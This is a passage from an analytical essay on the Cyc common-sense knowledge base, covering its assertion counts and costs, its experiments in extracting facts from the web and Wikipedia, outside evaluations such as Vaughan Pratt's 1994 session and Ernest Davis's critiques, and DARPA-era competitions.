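If both figures are right, most of the knowledge base can't be rules that took 80 minutes each to write. Even all 2,000 person-years would have produced only 3 million such rules, a tenth of the total. If the remaining assertions took two minutes each, the number of 80-minute rules falls to about 2.3 million. It falls further after subtracting the time spent on inference engines, editing tools and customers' projects.

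Lenat and Marcus described the contents differently, saying that staff wrote tens of millions of assertions by hand and that almost all of these are general rules of thumb. This could be true if many of the general statements were very simple. For example, "Surgeons are doctors" is general, and an experienced person could enter it in well under a minute once Cyc had both concepts.

The method they described also produces assertions in batches. Staff took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. One example was a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". A reader knows that the head is the horse's, and would know that a wet roof was the barn's. From this the staff could write that horses have heads, that barns don't, and that barns have roofs. They would then add that a thing with a head normally has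 only one, that two horses don't share a head, that a horse keeps the same head for life, and that the head faces forward, joins the body at the top of the neck and is about a tenth of the body's size. If a batch like this, with nine assertions, took 80 minutes, each assertion took about nine minutes, close to the overall average. But the 80-minute figure was for one rule, so this explanation works only if whoever made the estimate was thinking of a batch.

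Staff probably did not write all of the material line by line. An anonymous former employee, answering questions about Cycorp on an internet forum as catpolice, wrote that staff either entered assertions manually or set up processes for a particular field to "scrape things in". Lenat and Marcus mentioned that staff had "pointed Cyc to" the standard classification of living things and added one rule, that two groups are separate unless one includes the other. This suggests that the classification came from outside.

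In Lenat's 2018 breakdown, 416,000 of the 1.5 million concepts were categories and 42,000 were predicates, the relations and properties used to make statements. If the total includes both, about a million concepts were neither. Many of these are presumably particular things, such as people and places. Each would need at least one assertion to identify what kind of thing it is, and probably several more for its names and location.

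Cycorp wrote in 2021 that Cyc looks up data in outside databases when it needs them instead of importing them wholesale, which is some evidence that the knowledge base is not full of imported facts. Outsiders would need a breakdown of the full knowledge base by type and origin to settle the question. The arithmetic does show that the project could not have separately researched and tested 30 million rules at anything like the reported speed.

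The difference between eight minutes and eighty also affects how much work an application takes. In the 2021 overview, Cycorp reported that one network security program had required expanding the knowledge base by only one ten-thousandth, or about 2,500 assertions. At eight minutes each, that is two months' work for one person. At 80 minutes, it is about 20 months. Rules for a specialist program are likely to need substantial testing, so the longer figure seems more realistic. Even that would be a modest amount of work for a large company. The example quantifies Lenat's claim that new applications needed only a slight extension of Cyc, though Cycorp chose it.

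### Did assertions really get cheaper after 2015?

Liu calculated that an assertion cost about $5 from 1990 to 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. This sevenfold fall is roughly what a believer in the knowledge pump would hope to see, but Liu was unimpressed and suggested that the later assertions might have been easier to write, or that Cycorp had got better with practice, as most industries do.

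The published totals are too coarse to show whether the cost per assertion really fell. Finding the cost of the latest assertions means subtracting an earlier total from a later one, but the reported cost stayed at the same round number while the assertion count rose. It was $120 million in June 2017, when Cyc had 21 million assertions, and still $120 million in February 2018, when it had 24.5 million. With collaborators included, it was $200 million in both 2018 and 2022, by which time Cyc had gained another 5.5 million assertions. Taken literally, these figures mean that the last 9 million assertions cost nothing, which can't be right because the staff were still being paid.

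Staffing gives a better estimate than the frozen dollar totals. If 50 people worked on Cyc from 2018 to 2022, they put in 200 person-years and added 5.5 million assertions, or 27,500 per person-year, compared with 10,000 in the first decade. If the staff numbered only 30, the average implied by Lenat's 1,000 person-years over 33 years, the later rate was about 46,000. Output per person therefore rose to about three to five times its first-decade level. This estimate is rough, because an error of a few million in either assertion count would change it a lot.

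Ordinary practice could account for much of an increase that size. In many industries, the cost per unit falls by about 20 percent each time total production doubles. Going from one million assertions to 27 million takes nearly five doublings, which at that rate would cut the cost per assertion to about a third. Cycorp also built tools that would have lowered the cost. One helped staff generalize assertions semi-automatically, for example from "different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share parts." Another showed them any existing assertion that seemed to contradict the one they were adding.

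However, practice is a poor explanation for the pattern Liu found. Practice lowers costs gradually, but Liu's costs stayed at about $5 while the knowledge base grew from one million assertions to about five million, then fell sevenfold over the next two or three doublings. If the sudden fall was real, easier material is the likelier cause. Liu suggested that business rules are quick to formalize because a client has already written them down. This may be part of the explanation, but Cycorp said its work in fields such as medicine and banking had added only "thousands" of widely useful axioms to the shared knowledge base, while the count rose by millions. Imported lists or a broader definition of what to count would fit those numbers better.

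If the existing knowledge had made new assertions easier to add, a stable staff should have added more of them each year as the knowledge base grew. Instead, the published count went from 24.5 million in early 2018 to just "more than 25 million" in 2021. Lenat and Marcus credited games and language-understanding software with speeding up the work. But they also wrote that before each axiom went into the knowledge base, people still checked by hand whether it was true by default, how general it was and which microtheories it belonged in.

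## Whether Cyc learned by reading

The share of Cyc's new assertions that came from text, and the share of those that were right without human repair, would show how close Cyc came to passing Lenat's 1989 test for learning by reading. Both must be high, because a program would fail if it read well but added only a few facts a week, or if it turned whole newspapers into assertions but left people to find the half that were false.

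Most of the published evidence comes from experiments between 2005 and 2009. The experiments went fairly well for simple facts, such as when an organization was founded, but hardly dealt with the general rules that Cyc's builders cared about most.

### From English to CycL

Cyc's language software relies on a lexicon, a part of the knowledge base that links English words to Cyc's concepts. In 2006 Panton and colleagues counted over 20,000 single-word forms, 40,000 phrases and more than 100,000 proper names in it. The entry for "tree" records that the word is a countable noun and refers to the plant.

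The simplest way to use a lexicon is to spot keywords and ignore grammar. *Knowledge Begets Knowledge* (Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues, 2005) describes a tool that searched web pages about a kind of thing, such as cafés, and listed the nouns that could complete a statement like "cafés sell ___". The tool didn't work out what the pages said about each noun, so a person had to pick out the true statements.

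Templates use a little more of the sentence. A template for founding dates might produce the phrase "the African National Congress was founded in ___". The software searches a text for that phrase and tries to interpret the words after it as a date.

For full parsing, a program first works out the grammar of the whole sentence. The lexicon then supplies a piece of CycL for the verb, with blanks for the subject and object. The piece for "eat" has one blank for the eater and one for the food, so "Pip ate a fish" becomes something like this:

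```
(thereExists ?E
  (thereExists ?F
    (and
      (isa ?E EatingEvent)
      (performedBy ?E Pip)
      (isa ?F Fish)
      (consumedObject ?E ?F))))
```

In words, there is an eating event and a fish, Pip does the eating, and the fish is what Pip eats. This version leaves out the past tense.

Cyc can then check the result against its existing assertions. Panton and colleagues give the example of a page that calls Lenat "a prime example" of something. A parsing error could produce the claim that Lenat's occupation is prime number. Cyc would reject this claim because its assertions imply that no prime number is an occupation. Common sense was supposed to help with reading in this way.

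According to later accounts, Guha and Lenat reported in 1994 that Cyc could parse about 75 percent of the sentences in *USA Today*. Parsing here could mean translating a sentence into correct CycL or only finding its grammatical structure. The slow growth of the knowledge base is a reason to doubt the stronger interpretation. A daily newspaper prints thousands of sentences a week, so if Cyc had been turning most of them into sound assertions, the published count should have risen quickly, but it grew by only about half between 1990 and 2002.

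### Searching the web for missing facts

By 2005 Cycorp was using web searches to fill gaps in the knowledge base. *Searching for Common Sense* (Matuszek, Witbrock and colleagues, 2005) describes the method. The software starts with a gap, such as the founder of some organization, and uses templates to write search phrases for Google. It takes the words next to a matching phrase and tries to interpret them as the right kind of thing, in this case a person. It drops the resulting claim if Cyc already has it or can disprove it. Otherwise it rewrites the claim as a new English phrase, searches again, and drops the claim if no page contains that exact phrase. A person reviews whatever is left.

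In one trial the software found just over 1,000 candidate facts, which it sorted as follows.

| Result | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Already in the knowledge base | 384 |
| Contradicted the knowledge base | 4 |
| No match in the second search | 566 |
| New, and kept for review | 61 |

One reviewer judged 32 of the 61 candidate facts (52 percent) to be true. Panton and colleagues later gave a range of 50 to 70 percent, depending on the subject, and reported that the software found the facts it was looking for only 8 to 20 percent of the time. *Searching for Common Sense* also reports 77 "novel, correct facts", but that figure combines the 32 true candidates the software kept with 45 false ones it correctly rejected.

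The reviewer checked every candidate that passed the second search and found 32 true facts. The reviewer also checked 53 of the candidates that failed, about a tenth of them, and found 8 more. If that sample was typical, the search threw away about 85 true facts and kept only 27 percent of the true ones. Matuszek and colleagues thought the search rarely threw away anything true. It did keep 80 percent of the true facts the reviewer saw, but that figure leaves out the failed candidates the reviewer didn't check.

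By the same estimate, more than 500 of the new candidates were false, and Cyc's knowledge base could disprove only four of them. That count understates how much Cyc's knowledge helped, because the software had already discarded phrases that named the wrong kind of thing. Still, most mistakes on the web are plausible. Cyc could rule out the sculptor Auguste Rodin as the founder of Palestine Islamic Jihad because he died 72 years before the group began. But one false claim that passed every test was that the Jewish Defense League dates from the 1980s, and common sense would not reveal that mistake.

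The trial also required a lot of preparation by people, who chose 134 relations by trial and error and wrote 233 templates for them. The software looked for facts about the things Cyc had the most assertions about, on the assumption that these were the most interesting. Among people, these tended to be Cycorp's own staff rather than, say, heads of state.

*Automated Population of Cyc* (Shah, Schneider and colleagues, 2006) tried a similar method on 413 terrorist groups. The software looked for about 3,700 facts and interpreted 1,045 candidates, of which 324 passed the automatic checks. Human reviewers accepted 156 of these, or 48 percent. They judged only whether each fact was a reasonable interpretation of the web page, because checking whether it was true was often too difficult. The share of true facts could therefore have been lower.

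The results varied greatly with the kind of fact. Founding dates made up 102 of the 156 accepted facts. The reviewers accepted all ten facts about which organizations were a group's military or political wing, but only 4 of 39 about locations. In one case the software turned a description of a suburb as "located in Ku Klux Klan country" into the claim that the suburb was located in the Ku Klux Klan. In another it extracted "Clark County" but not the "Ohio" that followed.

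Ambiguous names caused 51 of the errors. For example, Bolivia and Colombia each have a group called the National Liberation Army, and the software mixed them up. Cyc already had entries for both groups, but the software couldn't reliably use the rest of the page to choose between them. Without these 51 errors, reviewers would still have accepted only 57 percent of the facts.

### Adding Wikipedia without checking each fact

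*“All You Can Eat” Ontology-Building* (Sarjant, Legg and colleagues, 2009) reported that Cycorp's web searches had added only 2,000 assertions, because each one needed a human check. Cyc's published size rose from 2.2 million assertions in mid-2004 to 3.2 million in 2005. If all 2,000 came in that period, they made up 0.2 percent of the growth. People filling in forms about terrorist attacks had already produced half a million assertions.

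Sarjant and colleagues at the University of Waikato in New Zealand added 35,000 concepts from Wikipedia to ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc for outside researchers, without having a person check them. They estimated that this enlarged ResearchCyc's common-sense knowledge by 30 percent.

Sarjant and colleagues started by matching Cyc's concepts with Wikipedia articles. Medelyan and Legg (2008), in *Integrating Cyc and Wikipedia*, had done this with an F-measure of 90 percent, scored against 9,333 matches that one person had made by hand. The F-measure falls when a program makes wrong matches or misses right ones. Sarjant's team was stricter, accepting a match only if it also worked from the article back to the concept.

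The program then looked for new members of Cyc's existing collections. If an article was in Wikipedia's category for comedians, and its first sentence linked to "comedian" after a phrase like "is a", the program added the article's subject to Cyc's collection of comedians. It found 57 percent of the new concepts this way. It found the other 43 percent without reading sentences, by comparing infoboxes, the panels of standard facts beside many articles. For example, the first sentence about the Oriental rat flea describes it as a parasite of rodents, but the article has the same type of infobox as other articles about fleas, so the program added it to the fleas.

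Twenty-two volunteers from outside the project judged a sample of 100 new concepts. A majority agreed that the program had put the concept in the right collection 88 percent of the time, and all of them agreed 57 percent of the time. They also judged whether the program had correctly classified each concept as an individual, like the dog Fido, or a collection, like dogs. This distinction is basic to CycL, but a majority agreed with the program only 68 percent of the time. By majority judgment, the program was therefore right on both counts for between 56 and 68 percent of the concepts. The true figure may be higher, because untrained people find the distinction confusing, as Sarjant and colleagues pointed out.

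Cyc also rejected about 3 percent of the assertions that the program tried to add, such as one that classed a person as a kind of research. Sarjant and colleagues inspected the rejections and found that 96 percent were justified. The hand-entered knowledge therefore helped catch errors, though many still got through.

Each new concept came with seven assertions on average, but many of these were labels: the article's title, its web address, its number in Wikipedia and its first sentence copied as a comment. Most of the rest classified the concept, for example, WXJC as a radio station. This information is useful, but it isn't what Lenat meant by common sense, because a writer can't assume that readers already know it.

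The most interesting result for the theory of the knowledge pump came from running the program again, when the new concepts let it make matches it had missed the first time. A second run on a tenth of the enlarged knowledge base found 1,661 more concepts, which suggested about 16,000 for the whole, or 46 percent as many as the first run. So Cyc's new knowledge did help it acquire more. But if each further run found 46 percent as many concepts as the one before, the total would level off at about 65,000, less than twice what the first run found. For growth to continue without new sources of text, each run would have to find at least as many concepts as the last.

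### What checking costs

When people have to judge every candidate, the time spent per good assertion is the time it takes to judge one candidate divided by the share of candidates that are right. If half are right and each candidate takes five minutes to judge, a good assertion takes ten minutes. The project estimated 80 minutes for a rule written by hand, so reading would make the staff eight times as productive.

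The people checking the software's candidates would still limit growth. At this rate, fifty people working 2,000 hours a year could add 600,000 assertions a year, and would need about 80 years to get from one million to the 50 million that Lenat had expected by the end of 1994. Perfect software would only halve the time per assertion, because each one would still take five minutes to check. The software would save no time if checking a candidate took 40 minutes, or if only one candidate in 16 was right.

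The saving also depends on how long people would take without the software. The eighty-minute estimate is for a rule, but the web searches found simple facts, which are much quicker to enter. Witbrock and colleagues reported that people filling in forms entered 96 facts an hour, or one every 38 seconds. They also timed people reviewing sentences that Cyc had guessed from its existing knowledge. Reviewers got through four a minute if they could skip the ones they weren't sure of, but one a minute if they had to look up the answer. The table applies these speeds to facts from the web and includes two of Cycorp's other tools.

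| Candidates | Share right | Time to judge one | Time per good one | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 50% | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Facts from the web, skipping doubtful ones | 50% | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Facts from the web, looking them up | 50% | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 38 seconds |
| Nouns from pages about a topic | 68% | 6 seconds | 9 seconds | 38 seconds |
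| Rules generated from facts, used unedited | 7.5% | 3 minutes | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| The same rules, with small corrections | 42.5% | 3 minutes | 7 minutes, plus editing | 20 minutes |

On these figures, searching the web was slower than filling in forms whenever reviewers had to look up the answers. The tool that listed nouns from web pages had the crudest method of reading but did best, because anyone could check its results at a glance, such as that cafés sell coffee. The last two rows cover software that looked for patterns in facts already in Cyc, so they measure learning but not reading. The rules this software produced saved time only if people were willing to correct them.

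As long as staff checked every assertion, Cyc could grow no faster than they could check. Shah and colleagues planned to let the software add the most reliable kinds of fact without review. Those facts would have to be very accurate, because Cyc combines assertions into long arguments. If each assertion has an independent 90 percent chance of being right, all ten assertions in a ten-step argument are right only 35 percent of the time. If each has a 99 percent chance, all ten are right 90 percent of the time.

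### The verdict on the forecast

People were still checking every axiom in 2023, when Lenat and Marcus admitted in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that Cyc's grasp of language was "often not good enough". They suggested that a language model could translate English into CycL and Cyc could then correct it. When GPT-3, a model from 2020, translated a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, it had the date touching the object, left out the person, and misused several relations, although the result looked nearly right at first.

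Lenat and Marcus also proposed a way to train the model. Cyc would translate one of its own assertions into English, the model would translate the English back into CycL, and the original assertion would be the correct answer. The idea is sensible, and one garbled sentence from an old model is very weak evidence about how well newer models would do. However, *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) points out, in discussing this proposal, that Cyc is proprietary and complex, which makes the method hard for outsiders to try.

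If a language model could read text and add what it found to Cyc, Cyc could get most of its new knowledge with little human effort and might finally pass Lenat's test. But that wouldn't support the theory behind his forecast, because the language model would be reading without a store of hand-entered common sense.

The forecasts of a crossover by the end of 1994 and by the mid-1990s both count as misses rather than as late, because the crossover still hadn't happened by 2023. Lenat's hope in 1995 that language understanding would take off within ten years didn't come true either. In 2005 he and the rest of the web-search team wrote that Cyc's original promise, to support learning from language as people do, "has not yet been fulfilled".

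Cyc never reached the 50 million entries forecast in 1989, but by 2016 it had passed the lower threshold of about 10 million set in the project's plans around 1990. Ten million was not enough for Cyc to learn by reading, unless the "facts" in those plans were much larger units than the assertions counted later.

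## Outside inspections of Cyc's everyday knowledge

Most published information about Cyc's contents comes from the people who built it. A few outsiders have questioned Cyc directly or searched the versions that Cycorp released. They could check whether an ordinary fact turns up when somebody asks for it, which a count of assertions doesn't show.

### Vaughan Pratt's visit in 1994

Vaughan Pratt, a theoretical computer scientist at Stanford, tried Cyc in 1994. Lenat had expected Cyc to be learning mostly on its own by the end of that year. In the Los Angeles Times, Hiltzik dates the visit to 1984, but the programmer Hal Finney (2001) pointed out the mistake when he discussed the article and Pratt's report on a mailing list.

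Pratt had two and a half hours with Cyc, supervised by a Cyc engineer. Some of the session impressed him, especially the way Cyc flagged inconsistencies between databases. He then tried common-sense questions, such as "Can people run?" and "How big is the Earth?", and Cyc seemed to get stuck searching for the relevant facts.

He had also brought a long list of prepared questions. Shawn Stoffer quotes a few of them in the student paper *CYC: Building HAL* (2000). One was to work out the difference in height between Tom and Harry, given the differences between Tom and Dick and between Dick and Harry. Others were whether Tom could be taller than himself, or shorter than Dick. Pratt never got to put the list to Cyc because, according to Finney, the questions were obviously far beyond what anyone could expect of it. In *AI humor of the day*, a forum thread from around January 2023 about ChatGPT's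 answers to Pratt's list, one participant incorrectly wrote that Cyc had been asked the same questions in 1994.

Finney summarized what Cyc did and didn't have, according to Pratt's report.

| Subject | In Cyc | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | It is food | It isn't drink |
| Food and drink | | Normally, nothing is both |
| Going without food | Lack of food causes hunger; people can die of starvation | Hunger and starvation are related |
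| Planets | Their relative sizes | Their actual sizes |
| The Earth | It has an atmosphere | The sky is blue |

Pratt later told Stanford Magazine that Cyc contained the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities, but not that you die without food. This seems to contradict Finney's summary, which includes the fact that people die of starvation, but both could be right. If Cyc had nothing connecting hunger with starvation, its inference engine could conclude that people without food get hungry, but not that they eventually die.

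Finney's impression was that nearly everything depended on whether somebody had entered the specific fact. Only a few facts had strong consequences built in, such as the link from "male" to "masculine". This is a serious criticism because Cyc's inference engine was supposed to fill gaps, but Finney was relying on a written account of one session.

### How Pratt and Lenat interpreted the results

According to Stoffer, Pratt ended his report by saying he had set his expectations too high. Stoffer wondered what, in that case, had made Cyc mature enough to base a company on. Pratt also wanted more objective measures of progress. Finney took this as a polite suggestion that Lenat should stop making claims he couldn't back up.

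By 2002 Pratt was blaming the project's premise. He told Stanford Magazine that researchers should work on making computers better at reasoning with facts instead of giving them more. Lenat called this attitude "physics envy", a wish for an equation of human thought that would fit on a T-shirt, and said that until someone found one, his way was the only way. His reply addressed research strategy but didn't explain why Cyc, after ten years of hand entry, had trouble with whether people can run.

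Cycorp's programmers told Pratt that they had fixed the flaw in Cyc's search. Inviting him back would have been the easiest way to demonstrate this. In 2001 Finney found no sign online that the project had invited Pratt or any other outsider to do another analysis.

Finney put Cyc at about half a million rules when Pratt saw it, soon after the staff had cut the knowledge base to a quarter of its size by removing redundant entries. This cleanup may help explain why the published count was no higher in 1995 than in 1990. By 2022 Cyc had roughly 60 times as many assertions, so Pratt's visit is poor evidence about the later system. But Pratt did inspect the right version for checking the 1989 forecast, which was about Cyc in 1994.

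### Missing facts and facts that can't be found

Pratt told Hiltzik, "Cyc didn't know what it knew." He thought the problem was that Cyc had no mechanism for finding specific facts. If so, some of the failures in 1994 occurred even though the relevant facts were in the knowledge base. Entering more assertions would not have fixed those failures and might have slowed the search.

An outside tester can't tell whether Cyc missed a question because it lacked the facts or because it failed to find them. If Cyc answers 48 percent of a set of questions, it could have 96 percent of the necessary facts and find them half the time, or have half the facts and find them 96 percent of the time. The project needs a better inference engine in the first case and many more years of hand entry in the second.

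In *Evaluating CYC* (2016), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who studies common-sense reasoning, suggested that evaluators first check whether Cyc contains the knowledge needed for each question. If it does and Cyc still fails, they would find out whether the inference techniques are too weak, the computation takes too long, or a wrong answer beats the right one. If the knowledge is missing, they would estimate how much work it would take to add it without spoiling the answers to other questions.

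Davis assumed that nearly everything in Cyc was true, because people had entered it by hand, so he thought evaluators needed to measure recall, the share of the required knowledge that Cyc could supply. Cox (2005) had also treated recall as the crucial question in *Assessing the Utility of ResearchCyc in Recognizing Textual Entailment*. He looked at using ResearchCyc, the version for outside researchers, in a Stanford program that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

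### Searching the released versions

*The Index and the Mechanical Mind*, an essay on Cyc and the history of indexes, describes a retrieval problem on the website for OpenCyc, the free version of Cyc. The site had a search box but no way to browse everything, and the search matched only Cyc's own English label for a concept or its name in CycL. A visitor who typed a slight variation would find nothing and could easily conclude that Cyc lacked the concept.

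The level of detail was also very uneven. OpenCyc divided "terrorist" into hundreds of subclasses, including one for terrorists who are also postmen and another for those who are dentists. The concept of gender appeared under a heading for intelligence analysts. The essay reports one visitor's quick, unsystematic look, but these oddities are what one would expect if work for particular customers had shaped parts of the general knowledge base.

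Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran studied ResearchCyc in *Usability of upper level ontologies* (2010). They already had experience with Cyc, having used its knowledge to improve web searches. They reported problems with learning ResearchCyc, understanding it, relying on it and connecting it to other systems.

Their most specific complaints were about microtheories. Anyone who asks Cyc a question has to choose a microtheory to ask it in. The inference engine uses only the assertions in that microtheory and in the more general ones above it. A question about Dracula will go unanswered in a microtheory that covers only the real world, even though Cyc has the assertion that Dracula is a vampire.

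ResearchCyc had over 20,000 microtheories to choose from, and in some subjects they were nested 50 levels deep. Many of the links between them were redundant, which made the structure hard to work out. Some microtheories were almost empty but difficult to rule out, and they didn't all represent knowledge in the same way. ResearchCyc held about 5 million facts, so the average microtheory had only around 250, and choosing badly could hide nearly everything relevant.

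These findings concern how usable Cyc was, not how much common sense it had. Experienced staff presumably knew which microtheories to use, but for an outsider, a fact in the wrong microtheory was about as unhelpful as a missing one. Davis wondered whether the 50 levels were a feature, an unavoidable result of Cyc's design, or just carelessness that needed fixing.

### What a few dozen questions can establish

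Even a well-run test with a few dozen questions would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator draws 40 questions at random from everything that adults take for granted, and Cyc answers 20 of them. The best estimate of its coverage is 50 percent, and the usual formula gives the standard error:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.079, or about 8 percentage points

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 to 65 percent, about two standard errors each way. Narrowing it to 5 points each way would take nearly 400 questions.

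Forty questions can still help to judge the forecast. The earlier calculation assumed that understanding a passage took ten independent facts. At 65 percent coverage, Cyc would have all ten for about 1.3 percent of passages, and at 35 percent it would have them for about 0.003 percent. Both figures are far too low for reading. On that model, forty questions could show that a system was a long way from reading, but not how much knowledge it still needed.

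Pratt's questions were not a random sample. Several of the gaps that Finney listed concern food, so a single weak area could account for more than one failure. Finney's summary doesn't provide a meaningful percentage either, because he paired facts that Cyc had with related ones that it lacked. A score of about half therefore results from how he wrote the summary.

Demonstrations chosen by the builder have the opposite bias. Hiltzik describes one for the Defense Department in which an engineer told Cyc they would be discussing anthrax. Cyc asked whether this meant the heavy metal band, the bacterium or the disease. When the engineer asked how toxic the bacterium was to people, Cyc replied that it assumed "people" meant human beings, since *People* magazine would not make sense. In another example, a request for a picture of people relaxing brought up a photo of men holding surfboards.

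These are good examples of what Cyc was for, and they show that the mechanism could work, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it did. If a program can handle only one request in 20, a builder who tries 200 will still have about ten successes to show visitors. To estimate the success rate, an outsider would need to know about the failures too, or choose the requests.

### Thousands of questions from ten templates

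A larger set of questions doesn't help much if the questions are all alike. Cyc generated CycIC, a set of common-sense questions, for testing other AI systems. Davis (2020), in *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, studied the questions to learn about Cyc itself. Ten of the templates he listed account for 2,725 questions.

In 639 questions built from one template, April misses a call at a certain hour and returns it some hours later. There are only 288 ways to combine an hour of the day with a delay of 1 to 12 hours, so many of the questions are repeats, and one appears word for word eight times. Another 673 questions are about bets, such as a bet that no machine tool is pasta. The bet is won in all or almost all of them, so a program can ignore what the bet was about and match the winner's profession to one of the answers.

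Some of the questions were wrong. One asked which part of a Suzuki must be free of problems if the car has just passed inspection, and offered both the muffler and a tinted window. Davis pointed out that a car would fail if either was broken. Other questions were strangely worded, such as one that referred to "fallings asleep" as something that might typically last a few hours.

Davis concluded that Cyc had a huge classification of things and their properties, along with "a random collection of inference techniques". The first part is well supported, since the questions cover subjects as varied as moon snails and candy thermometers. The second is less certain, because the people who designed the templates may have wanted questions that were easy to produce in bulk, so the templates may not show the best that Cyc could do.

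### The lack of a published evaluation

By 2015, after three decades of work, nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents, abilities and limitations. Several organizations had evaluated it without publishing their results. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of Cyc was common sense and how much was specialized material on subjects like medical records or terrorism.

In 2016, Davis gave some reasons why Cyc was hard for outsiders to evaluate that were not entirely Cycorp's fault. Cyc had no single task to be judged on, as a translation program has translation. An outsider who made up a set of problems wouldn't know which ones were fair. Cyc was also so hard for newcomers to use that any serious evaluation would need the cooperation of Cycorp's staff.

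He asked the Cyc team to publish an overview of what Cyc contained, a detailed account of at least one subject it handled well, and a substantial collection of examples it could really solve. The examples should include variations showing why Cyc didn't follow the wrong line of reasoning, because having the right rules is only useful if the wrong ones don't interfere. He found the number of published examples "astonishingly small", and most of them needed little more than looking up something's category. He also asked whether the team still aimed to encode the 400 encyclopedia articles, and how close it had come.

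Davis suggested staffing the outside evaluation with four or five experts working several months each over a couple of years, a similar number of consultants working less, and a Cyc employee for perhaps two months. Even ten people working six months each would put in five person-years, or 0.25 percent of the 2,000 that Cycorp says went into Cyc. He wanted the evaluation to tell other researchers what Cyc could do for them, not to grade it. If Cycorp thought a proposed test was misdirected, it could explain why and design its own.

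Davis acknowledged one piece of outside evidence in Cyc's favor, which was that its customers had kept paying the bills for 30 years. He inferred that they must have been reasonably satisfied, but he couldn't tell what they were satisfied with because he didn't know how they used Cyc.

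## Competitions and experiments that put Cyc beside other systems

A customer's satisfaction with Cyc doesn't show whether a smaller system would have done the same job. Between 1998 and about 2003, four projects either gave Cyc the same task as other systems or used it as a component of one. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran two of them. Vulcan Inc., owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid for the third, and the fourth was at IBM.

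| Project | Task | Cyc's rivals | What it mainly tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Performance Knowledge Bases, 1998 | Questions about an invented Gulf crisis | A team led by the contractor SAIC | Broad, shallow knowledge |
| High-Performance Knowledge Bases, 1998 | Ways around a destroyed bridge | Two university systems | Specialist knowledge and planning |
| Rapid Knowledge Formation, early 2000s | Entering pages of a biology textbook | A tool from SRI International | Ease of entry |
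| Project Halo pilot, 2002 | A chemistry examination | SRI and Ontoprise | Specialist knowledge, reasoning and explanation |
| IBM's question answering, about 2002–03 | Spotting absurd answers | None | Everyday knowledge |

These projects tested abilities that Cyc was supposed to need for reading, and the claim that existing knowledge makes new knowledge easier to add. None tested whether Cyc could learn by reading, so they are only indirect evidence about that forecast.

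### An invented crisis in the Persian Gulf

DARPA's High-Performance Knowledge Bases program cost $34 million over three years. It was supposed to let developers quickly build knowledge bases of about a million rules, axioms or frames, and reuse them in later military systems. Its main test, in June 1998, used a fictional crisis in which fighting between Saudi Arabia and Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz. The competing systems had to answer questions an intelligence analyst might ask.

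One such question was what risks Iran could expect if it sponsored a terrorist attack in Saudi Arabia. *Ontology Construction Tool Kit* (Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues, 2000) gives an acceptable answer, which was that this would violate international norms and so might lead to sanctions. The organizers made the questions by filling in the blanks of published templates, which allowed billions of combinations, too many for any team to prepare an answer to each one.

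The software company Teknowledge led one team, which included Cycorp and used all of Cyc. SAIC's team combined smaller knowledge bases and several inference engines from universities and SRI, a research institute in California. SAIC's team also used Cyc's "upper ontology", a released set of about 3,000 very general terms, so the contest compared all of Cyc with a small part of Cyc combined with other systems.

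In 1998 Cyc had slightly fewer than a million axioms, fewer than 2 percent of which were simple facts like those in an almanac. To prepare for the first year's questions, the Cyc team added about 8,000 concepts and 80,000 assertions. The assertions amounted to about 8 percent of the knowledge base, far more than the "slight extension" Lenat later said an application needed. At eight minutes per assertion, the average implied by Cyc's later totals, writing them would take one person more than five years. The real effort was probably smaller because collaborators and automated processes supplied some of the material.

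Experts graded more than 1,500 answers from 0 to 3 on correctness, explanation, sources, and how well the system had represented the question in its formal language. Each batch had about 110 questions. The table gives the share of *answered* questions that got full marks for correctness.

| Batch | Cyc team | SAIC's team |
|---|---|---|
| Sample questions, released well in advance | Nearly 80% | Nearly 70% |
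| New questions | About 60% | About 60% |
| The same questions, after four days of repairs | About 70% | About 70% |
| More new questions of a similar kind | About 60% | About 60% |
| Three batches after a change to the scenario | About 10 points higher | About 10 points lower |

The organizers were pleased that total scores rose after the repairs and stayed up on similar new questions. But the share of answered questions that earned full marks fell back to about 60 percent. The repairs may therefore have helped the systems attempt more questions without making their answers to new ones much more reliable.

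The Cyc team answered more questions than SAIC's team in every batch, and got more of them right. The gap was wider when each answer was judged by its lowest mark on the four criteria, as it would be by a user who needs all four met. By this standard, the Cyc team scored 2 or 3 about twice as often as SAIC's, though neither team did very well.

This is Cyc's best result in any of these contests, and it came on the task that needed the broadest knowledge. The ten-point lead after the scenario changed also fits the idea that general knowledge helps with surprises. But the Cyc team had a mature system, Cycorp's own staff and 80,000 assertions written for the test, so we can't tell from the test how much of the lead came from common sense. Cyc's system also translated all the questions from English automatically, while SAIC's translated very few. But the questions followed a fixed grammar, which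 made this much easier than reading a newspaper.

### Getting past a destroyed bridge

The same program had a narrower contest about repairs and detours. Systems were given a damaged bridge or tunnel, the local terrain and the enemy's engineering equipment, and had to work out how the enemy could get through and how long it would take. This helps planners choose targets, because bombing a bridge achieves little if the enemy can easily ford the river beside it.

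Two of the four systems, Teknowledge's and the University of Edinburgh's, used Cyc. They finished behind systems from the University of Southern California and George Mason University, which the graders judged to be working at an expert level. Southern California's system attempted every problem but made some mistakes. George Mason's attempted fewer but got more of them right. Edinburgh's answers were also quite accurate but covered even fewer problems. Teknowledge's answers were more uneven.

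Cyc's general knowledge saved Teknowledge some work. The team needed only one rule to state that using something as a device requires control over it. Cyc already had a concept that covered a bulldozer cutting into a riverbank, a plow clearing mines and a vehicle removing rubble, so the rule applied to all three. However, nobody had built a planner on Cyc before, and 13 years of hand entry had not recorded the preconditions of actions in a form a planner could use. The team therefore had to start by describing actions in terms of what must be true before each one.

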